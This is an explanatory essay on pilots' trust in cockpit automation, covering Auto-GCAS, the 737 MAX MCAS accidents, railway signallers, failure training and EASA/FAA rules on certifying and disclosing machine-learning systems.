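Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on the first year of interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They asked pilots how well they understood the system, how their opinions had developed, and what stories they had heard about it. They concluded that pilots generally received it well and trusted it appropriately. Scepticism again helped, and so did reliable performance, particularly the lives saved, which are easier to remember than a percentage from a test report.

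Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which protected their trust in the system as a whole. This explanation is useful if it is correct, because a pilot who knows that a particular sensor has failed can doubt the system until someone replaces the sensor and then trust it again. But if the fault is in the software, a pilot who blames the hardware would excuse an error that will recur.

Two findings surprised Ho and colleagues. Pilots reported that activations did not harm reputation, and the arrowheads seemed able to change how pilots flew in operations, as some of the test pilots had feared.

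The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. Either figure is strong evidence that the system works, but these figures don't measure how often pilots switched it off when they needed it or took extra risks because they had it.

### Openness, performance and participation

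The Auto-GCAS programme was open with its pilots and succeeded, but openness was only one of several things that could have produced their trust.

| Possible cause | What happened | What else it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Test pilots knew how and why the engineers had designed the system, and the display showed when it was about to act | The system was good, so there was little bad news to disclose |
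| Performance | The system rarely interfered, and it recovered the aircraft when it should | Pilots who saw this also knew how the system worked |
| Participation | Pilots' limits of comfort became a design requirement | Taking part improved the system itself and may have given pilots a stake in it |

The order of events gives a little evidence about why pilots trusted the system. Test pilots trusted the developers before they had seen the system perform, so performance cannot explain all of their trust. Their trust then rose as they flew with the system, which its performance explains better than disclosure does. Pilots also don't have to take part in development to trust a system, because the operational pilots had not taken part and mostly trusted it too.

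This evidence still doesn't separate the effect of openness on trust from the effect of performance. There was no comparison group of pilots who flew with an equally good system that nobody had explained to them, or of pilots who had full information about a bad system and should therefore have trusted it less. The test pilots and engineers had also worked on Auto-GCAS, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have biased their answers in its favour.

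Participation probably helped most by changing the product. If the engineers had chosen a four-second threshold without pilots and documented it perfectly, pilots would have understood why the system kept interrupting them, but many would still have switched it off. Makers of AI for airliners could learn from this. If a pilot tells them early on that a recommendation comes too late or that a fuel margin is too small, they can correct the aid instead of only explaining it.

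### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots knew that Auto-GCAS could take control from them, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots were unaware of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was conventional software that followed written rules, not machine learning, and anyone with access to the rules could have explained them in a paragraph.

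Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS was meant to compensate. If a sensor indicated a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

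The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut electrical power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Afterwards they reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or what they had done to stop them.

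The next morning, the same aircraft flew as Flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew kept countering it but never cut the power to the stabiliser, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### What the manuals left out

The pilots' operations manual did not explain MCAS, and neither did the training. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA agreed, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing was also extending MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser much further. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not know about this change. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff about MCAS.

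Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and older 737s small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Pilots who already flew older 737s could qualify for the MAX with a computer-based course.

Boeing expected pilots to cope with a faulty MCAS activation without knowing that MCAS existed. They already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which told them to cut off its power, and Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by simulating only the stabiliser's movement. The tests left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and messages that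 the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

The Lion Air crew therefore had several apparently separate problems shortly after take-off. A pilot who knew about MCAS could have connected them, because a single false sensor reading would explain both the stall warning and the nose-down movements. Without that knowledge, a pilot had no obvious reason to think the stabiliser would respond to the sensor. The stabiliser's movements were also misleading, because the checklist described continuous movement, but MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped when the pilots used their switches. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing information in manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the accident.

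A message should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but, in another omission, did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air accident. The message was not working on the Lion Air aircraft.

These pilots had never heard of MCAS, so it makes little sense to ask whether they trusted it too much or too little. They still relied on it every time they flew the aircraft by hand.

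### What disclosure could and could not have done

Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Both described how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down movements, and told pilots to use the existing checklist. Neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing named in a message to airlines a few days later.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had the same kind of fault. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the bulletin instructed. By then the aircraft was out of balance and flying very fast, and they could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. The flight data indicate that the power later came back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. When the Ethiopian authorities published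 their final report in 2022, the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that it did not sufficiently address the crew's performance, including their control of speed.

The second accident shows that a warning may achieve little when the design leaves no margin for error. MCAS would have remained dangerous even if Boeing had described it fully in every manual, because it depended on one sensor, could act repeatedly and could move the stabiliser far enough to overpower the pilots' control columns. Full disclosure would have improved a crew's chances of diagnosing the fault, which might have saved Flight 610. But each later crew facing the fault would still have had to diagnose it and respond correctly within seconds to minutes, close to the ground and with a stall warning going off. After the first accident, the FAA estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life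 of the fleet if nobody fixed the software.

Telling engineers and regulators about MCAS might have achieved more than telling pilots, because engineers and regulators could demand a different design. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. Pilots now learn about MCAS and train for its failure in a simulator.

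Comparing the 737 MAX with Auto-GCAS does not isolate the effect of openness, because the Auto-GCAS engineers told pilots more and also built a safer system, with "do no harm" as the first requirement. The 737 MAX is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a crew has more trouble diagnosing a fault in a function they do not know about. A learned system could put crews in a similar position even if its maker withheld nothing, because it might respond to a particular input without anyone knowing.

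### Understanding among railway signallers

Disclosure matters to users mainly if it leads to understanding. In *Understanding Is Key*, a field study that measured both understanding and behaviour, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres. The signallers worked with Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late trains go first. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can let it work, set a route before it does, or disable it on a section of track.

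An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system. On average, they spent 48 per cent of the time just monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things other than signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent.

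After the observation, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues grouped the signallers by how much they intervened relative to others at the same workstation, then compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most.

The low-intervention group agreed more with "I understand how ARS works", "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" and "I trust ARS". The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought the system was, and they differed on only one of the six statements about its reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, contrary to what most laboratory experiments suggest.

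However, the result about competence has a simpler explanation. All the signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and they tended to agree that it coped badly with disruption. Views this similar cannot explain why some signallers intervened more than others. If the system had become unreliable, they might all have intervened more, however well they understood it. Understanding could explain differences in intervention among users of a system that is already reliable, which would still make it important for certified avionics.

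The statistics are also fragile. Balfe and colleagues compared 19 statements for monitoring, intervention and free time, a total of 57 tests, and about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, which is more than chance would usually produce, though answers to similar statements tend to be correlated. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, which makes it harder to argue that intervention reflects a stable level of trust.

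The study also did not establish whether the interventions were necessary. Balfe and colleagues classed them as disuse of the automation, but a signaller who prevents a bad routing decision is using it correctly. Signallers with more free time were more likely to find the system easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were uncertain. They might have understood the system well enough to know when they could safely look away, or they might have become complacent. To distinguish these possibilities, the observer would have needed to record the system's errors and who noticed them.

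These signallers also built their understanding over years of daily use, so their answers do not show that a document would have given it to them on the first day. A pilot who rarely uses a diversion aid has to gain a similar understanding in a classroom or simulator.

### Practising with failures

An instructor can use a simulator to show pilots failures they may never encounter in service. Describing the failures is cheaper, and EASA's latent explainability relies partly on pilots remembering such descriptions. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures has an effect beyond that of hearing about them. They trained 24 people to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while the others encountered wrong diagnoses during training.

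In the test that followed, participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more of the information they needed, but still not all of it. About a fifth of the 24 participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be those who had checked least.

With so few participants, the experiment could detect a difference in checking much more easily than one in errors, and the participants were not pilots. But the result is some evidence that seeing an aid fail changes behaviour in a way that a warning does not. It fits the engine-fire simulation, in which airline pilots did not act on what they knew.

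The way instructors present failures also affects what pilots learn. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested how 18 airline pilots handled emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency appeared in the form they knew from training, but their responses were slower and more varied when similar emergencies came unexpectedly. An instructor who always announced "now the fuel estimate will fail" would give pilots no practice in noticing the failure themselves.

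Failure training could also make pilots too suspicious. A simulator session in which the diversion aid failed five times out of ten might lead pilots to believe that it is wrong half the time and to reject good advice on ordinary flights. To avoid this, the instructor could include several icing cases, with the aid right in some and wrong in others, alongside many correct recommendations in other conditions. The instructor would also need to tell pilots that failures are much rarer in service than in the session. By the end, pilots should know which conditions call for calculating fuel from the actual burn, and should have done that calculation under time pressure.

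Airlines would need to repeat the simulator session in which pilots see the system make a wrong recommendation. In the memory model that Lebiere and colleagues proposed, the memory of a single error would soon fade over months of uneventful flights. Regular refreshers would renew it, and would also let the airline correct what pilots remember about the system when the maker retrains the model.

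## Certification and the rules on disclosure

Aviation authorities largely decide which weaknesses the makers of cockpit systems must look for and whom the makers must tell about them. The authorities are still writing these rules for software built with machine learning.

### How certification replaces inspection

Pilots cannot inspect most of what they rely on, so the manufacturer must show an authority such as EASA or the FAA that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Its evidence includes test results and an assessment of how the system could fail and how much harm each failure would do. If the authority accepts the evidence, it approves the design and the flight manual. EASA also approves the minimum pilot training for a new aircraft type.

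EASA examines some of the evidence itself and leaves the rest to the company's own engineers, so a pilot who trusts the certificate is also trusting those engineers. EASA decides how much to examine based on how novel and complex the design is, how serious a failure would be, and the company's record.

Existing rules require some openness towards pilots. On large aeroplanes, equipment must behave in a way the crew can predict, and the flight manual must include any information that the aircraft's design makes necessary for safe operation. These rules also cover learned software. But the manufacturer and the authority have to judge what is necessary, and for the 737 MAX they judged that pilots did not need to read about MCAS.

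### Learning assurance

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They break the requirements into smaller parts on the way down, then test the parts and finally the whole on the way up. For learned software, EASA redraws the V as a W. The extra strokes in the middle cover collecting the data, training the model and verifying the result. EASA calls this work learning assurance, which aims to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model performs as required.

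Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers might begin by describing who will use the system, for what, and under which conditions. This description should be clear to people without technical training and include scenarios outside the system's limits. Developers would then define the operational domain of the whole system.

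The learned component then gets its own, more detailed specification, called the operational design domain. For the diversion aid, the operational domain might include "flight on one engine" and "icing". The operational design domain would add the range of each model input, such as airspeed or fuel flow, and how often different values occur. Engineers can compare this specification with the training data to see what is missing.

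Werner and colleagues tried their method on a collision-avoidance system. The original system looks up its instructions in a table too large for current certified hardware. A neural network can compress the table but introduces errors, which an added "safety net" corrects. Engineers can correct the errors because the table contains the right answer for every entry. Nobody has such a table for diversions, so the maker of a diversion aid has to argue from a sample of cases.

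EASA sets objectives for learning assurance but, as Werner and colleagues point out, does not specify the tools or processes for meeting them. Industry groups are preparing a standard for this purpose, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which they expected to publish in 2026.

### A gap in the data, from developer to pilot

Suppose, with invented figures, that the maker of the diversion aid has records of 100,000 real and simulated diversions. Of these, 5,000 were on one engine and 1,300 were in heavy icing. If the two conditions occurred independently, only about 65 diversions combined them. The maker sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, so the test set has about 13 such cases among 20,000. The aid gets eight of the 13 wrong, but this lowers its overall accuracy on the test set by only 0.04 percentage points.

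An engineer who checks each condition separately will miss the gap. Checking combinations would reveal it, but if the model has 20 inputs and the engineer divides each into five ranges, there are 4,750 combinations of two ranges and 142,500 combinations of three, which is more than the number of records. Engineers therefore need pilots or other experts to say which combinations matter.

Once the maker has found the gap, it should first try to close it, for example by simulating more icing flights or replacing the learned fuel estimate with a conventional calculation. The maker would need at least 59 new test cases, with no errors, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a retrained aid is wrong less than one time in 20 in these conditions. If the maker instead excludes the condition from the operational domain, the weakness remains and the crew has to work around it.

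In that case, the certifier needs to see the 65 records and the eight errors, because a figure for overall accuracy would hide them. The certifier also has to judge whether a crew flying on one engine in icing could manage without the estimate. If not, it should refuse approval, however clearly the maker has described the problem.

If the certifier accepts the limit, somebody has to turn it into an instruction for pilots, such as calculating fuel from the actual burn. Airlines then write their own manuals and courses from the maker's documents, and the instruction could become vaguer or disappear in either. A regulator that checked only the maker's flight manual would not notice.

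### Explanations that a certifier can test

The instruction also has to fit what the crew sees in flight. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02 of its concept paper) sets objectives for the explanations that pilots receive. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance has been established, and to alert users if they are not. Training should cover what pilots do when they receive such an alert.

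These objectives have no numerical pass mark. The table suggests evidence that the maker of the diversion aid could offer for each.

| Objective | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Suitable level of detail | Simulator trials in which crews with a failed engine use the explanation to accept right advice and reject wrong advice |
| Suitable timing | Recordings showing that crews see the fuel assumptions before they commit to an airport |
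| More detail on request | Trials showing that busy pilots remember the function and can find what they need |
| Validity | Tests that change one input at a time and compare the effect with the reason on the display |
| Warning outside the operational domain | Counts of missed and false warnings on flights inside and outside the domain |

The warning is probably the most valuable of these for the icing flight, and also the hardest to get right. A simple monitor that checks whether each input is within its permitted range would not give a warning in this case, because the training data include plenty of icing and plenty of flights on one engine. EASA therefore wants monitoring to consider the data's distribution as well as their range.

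A more sensitive monitor will also raise more false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the diversions that combine icing with one engine, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. With 65 such diversions in 100,000, only about one warning in 18 would be genuine. Pilots might learn to ignore it, as they do with other alarms that are usually false. The maker could reduce false alarms by designing the monitor to check specifically for this known combination, but that would not help with gaps that nobody has found.

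### Proposals and binding rules in December 2026

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance describes what EASA expects to require, and companies may use it to prepare for approval. It is not law, but EASA can apply parts of it to a particular product through a document called a certification review item. A non-binding objective can therefore become a practical condition of approval for one company, and other companies and pilots may not learn the terms.

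The proposal closest to becoming a formal standard is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published in November 2025. It contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

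Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training press article, quotes EASA on what the draft would require. Organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and show that their training and test data represent it. They would also have to keep the two datasets independent, monitor performance in service, and keep records that investigators can use. Systems could not keep learning in service, and companies would introduce new versions of a model through a controlled process. This would also help pilots, because a description of a model's weaknesses would stay correct until the next approved update.

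EASA drafted the proposal with help from a group that included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Companies like these know what is practical, but they also have an interest in how much they have to disclose.

| Text | Status | Effect on the maker of a cockpit product |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules on airworthiness, operations and pilot training | In force | Binding, but not written for learned software |
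| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, unless EASA applies it to a particular product |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | None yet |
| Second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 | None yet |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | None yet |

The September entries come from Ryan, and EASA does not appear to have adopted either proposal since. The second matters a great deal for disclosure to pilots. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the official outline of this rulemaking task, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including separate ones for aircraft design, air operations and aircrew. The icing instruction would have to pass through all three areas. Strict requirements for the designer would achieve little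 unless the operations and training rules required airlines to pass the information on.

Proposed Issue 03 covers operations with nobody on board to read an explanation. If a remote supervisor looks after several aircraft, the system has to show which one needs attention and leave the supervisor time to act. If nobody supervises the flight, people can find the model's faults only before or after it. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for the decision in such cases.

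### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since August 2024 and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires makers to give clear instructions to the organisations that use these systems, including each system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must include information about the training data. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, rejecting its output and stopping it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias.

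For an airliner, the user organisation in Article 13 would be the airline, and the person overseeing the system under Article 14 would usually be the pilot. Together, the two articles would cover much of what the crew needs to know about icing. However, they do not apply directly to cockpit products. Aviation has its own safety laws, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in sectors with such laws.

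One of those provisions is Article 108, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces. It amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that, when the European Commission adopts certain rules on AI safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This instruction leaves the people writing the rules room to adapt Articles 13 and 14 to aviation. A pilot cannot rely on it to demand an explanation from a manufacturer. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards carrying out the instruction.

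Article 108 originally covered rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, according to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. These articles deal with aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The EU describes the change as a technical correction, but it closes a significant gap for pilots, because the original version left out the rules that govern what airlines teach them.

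The new law also postpones the high-risk requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU's general product safety laws. Neither date applies to cockpit AI, whose deadline depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

Article 108 also applies only to "safety components", which the new law defines more narrowly, according to the European Parliament's summary. A function like Recommended Cruise Level, whose bad advice mostly wastes fuel, might fall outside that definition. A diversion aid is much more likely to qualify, even though the crew makes the decision. EASA could still set requirements for either under ordinary aviation law.

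### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no comparable list of objectives for explaining AI to pilots. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for approving AI within the existing aviation rules, starting with low-risk uses and drawing on industry standards. It warns against treating AI as a person and says responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. In practice, the FAA works out the details with each applicant, as it did with Collins Aerospace for Recommended Cruise Level.

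The FAA's approach lets it learn from real products before writing general rules, and avoids requiring explanations that may turn out not to help. But its agreements with individual companies are usually confidential, so pilots and other manufacturers cannot see what it accepted as sufficient. Anyone can read EASA's drafts, which makes them easier to criticise, though its agreements on individual products are usually confidential too.

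US law is stricter than EU law about disclosing systems that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which Congress passed after the 737 MAX accidents, makers of airliners must tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any such system. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe the system and how pilots should respond if it fails. The law would cover a diversion aid that turned the aircraft by itself, but probably not one that only recommended an airport, even though wrong advice can also mislead a crew.

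*FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the two agencies will regularly review joint work on certification, flight deck automation and data sharing. Coordination matters to pilots because the same product may fly under both authorities. If only one of them required a warning about icing, what a crew knew could depend on where their airline was based.

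### What aviation professionals told EASA

Certification can support trust only if people have some confidence in the certifier. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI. It ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and drew 231 valid responses. About 80 per cent of respondents worked in technical areas and 17 per cent in national authorities. The published profile does not count pilots separately, so the results cannot be treated as pilots' opinions.

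Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each use from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI | Average of the three ratings |
|---|---|
| Assigning airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Working in a team with an air traffic controller | 4.71 |
| Assigning crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| Starting a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
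| Assisting with maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a pilot's body to estimate workload | 4.18 |
| Replacing a controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight (3.62 for comfort) |

The average across all three ratings was 4.4. Acceptance averaged 4.34 and trust 4.28, both close to the neutral point of 4. In its press release, EASA (2025) mistakenly described 4.4 as the average acceptance of AI and took it as a sign of "cautious optimism". Berlenga's own interpretation, that respondents had no very clear opinion, seems closer to the data.

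About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses, but this does not mean that two-thirds of professionals oppose AI in aviation. Each person had eight chances to reject something, so if the answers were independent, a rejection rate of only 13 per cent for each use would produce the same result. The real rate was probably higher, because someone who rejects one use of AI is more likely to reject another.

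Some respondents were concerned about the systems themselves, citing problems such as poor performance and badly defined operational domains, which testing and clear limits could address. Others worried about privacy, accountability and threats to their jobs, and explaining a system's recommendations would do little to address these concerns.

Respondents were much more certain about regulation. For every use that the existing rules did not cover, at least about 80 per cent wanted regulation, and more than 90 per cent wanted it for teaming with AI and for monitoring pilots' bodies. They wanted EASA to lead supervision, with support from national authorities. However, EASA had sent the survey to its own AI community, and people who follow the agency's work may trust it more than others do. The survey also had no question about whether respondents would rely on a product more, or more wisely,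 once EASA had approved it.

### Reasons for withholding information

Makers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Training data can take years to collect, and a competitor with a model's weights could copy much of its behaviour. But an authority can examine the data and weights in confidence, and pilots don't need them. A competitor who read the instruction about fuel in icing would learn that the model has a weakness, but almost nothing about how to build a better model. The instruction is not a trade secret, even if publishing it might lose the maker some sales.

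It is harder to decide whether to publish detailed test results. Airlines could use them to compare products before buying, and independent researchers could use them to check the authority's judgement. But competitors could also learn which conditions the maker thought worth testing. As a compromise, authorities could agree on a common set of conditions for each type of product and publish every maker's results for those, while keeping the test cases secret, which would also make it harder for makers to train their models to pass. Makers might still neglect conditions outside the published set, so the authority would have to test some of those too.

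Security can justify keeping a model's weights confidential. An attacker who has them can spend as long as they like searching for inputs that make the model fail, such as a pattern that a camera system mistakes for empty sky. Knowing that the system performs poorly in haze would help the attacker much less, because they cannot produce haze over an airport.

Attackers can exploit some limits. If the diversion aid accepts false GPS positions, a public warning would show them what to try. But pilots would still need to know to check the aircraft's position by other means, and an instruction given to thousands of pilots will not stay secret for long. The authority would do better to require a fix before approval than to depend on secrecy.

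The risk of overload is a good reason to give pilots only a short page. Issue 02 alone is 283 pages long, and the evidence for one product could be far longer. But that risk does not justify withholding the evidence from authorities, airline training departments or other people with the time and skill to study it.

### Access for investigators and pilots' representatives

After an accident, European investigators have a legal right to relevant records held by the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities. With the model and its recorded inputs, they could reproduce a learned system's wrong recommendation, but only the training data would show that the maker had just 65 relevant diversions. If the maker had deleted that data after certification, investigators could not find the cause of the error.

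Halldale reports that the European Cockpit Association wants the workings of AI systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure and when improvements are needed. Investigators can partly meet this demand by publishing their findings, but they usually become involved only after something has gone wrong. Pilots' representatives generally have no right to see the certification evidence before then.

In the United States, pilots' unions can take part in NTSB accident investigations, under rules that restrict what they may disclose. Following this partial precedent, an authority could let a few technically qualified pilots examine the evidence on a system's limits before approving it, under a confidentiality agreement. These pilots would have interests of their own, so the authority should keep the final decision.

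Pilots would be especially good judges of the instructions. A certifier may be satisfied with a manual that tells the crew to calculate fuel from the actual burn, but a pilot might ask who will do the calculation while one crew member flies the aircraft and the other works through the engine checklist. If nobody has a good answer, the maker can still add an automatic calculation before the product enters service.
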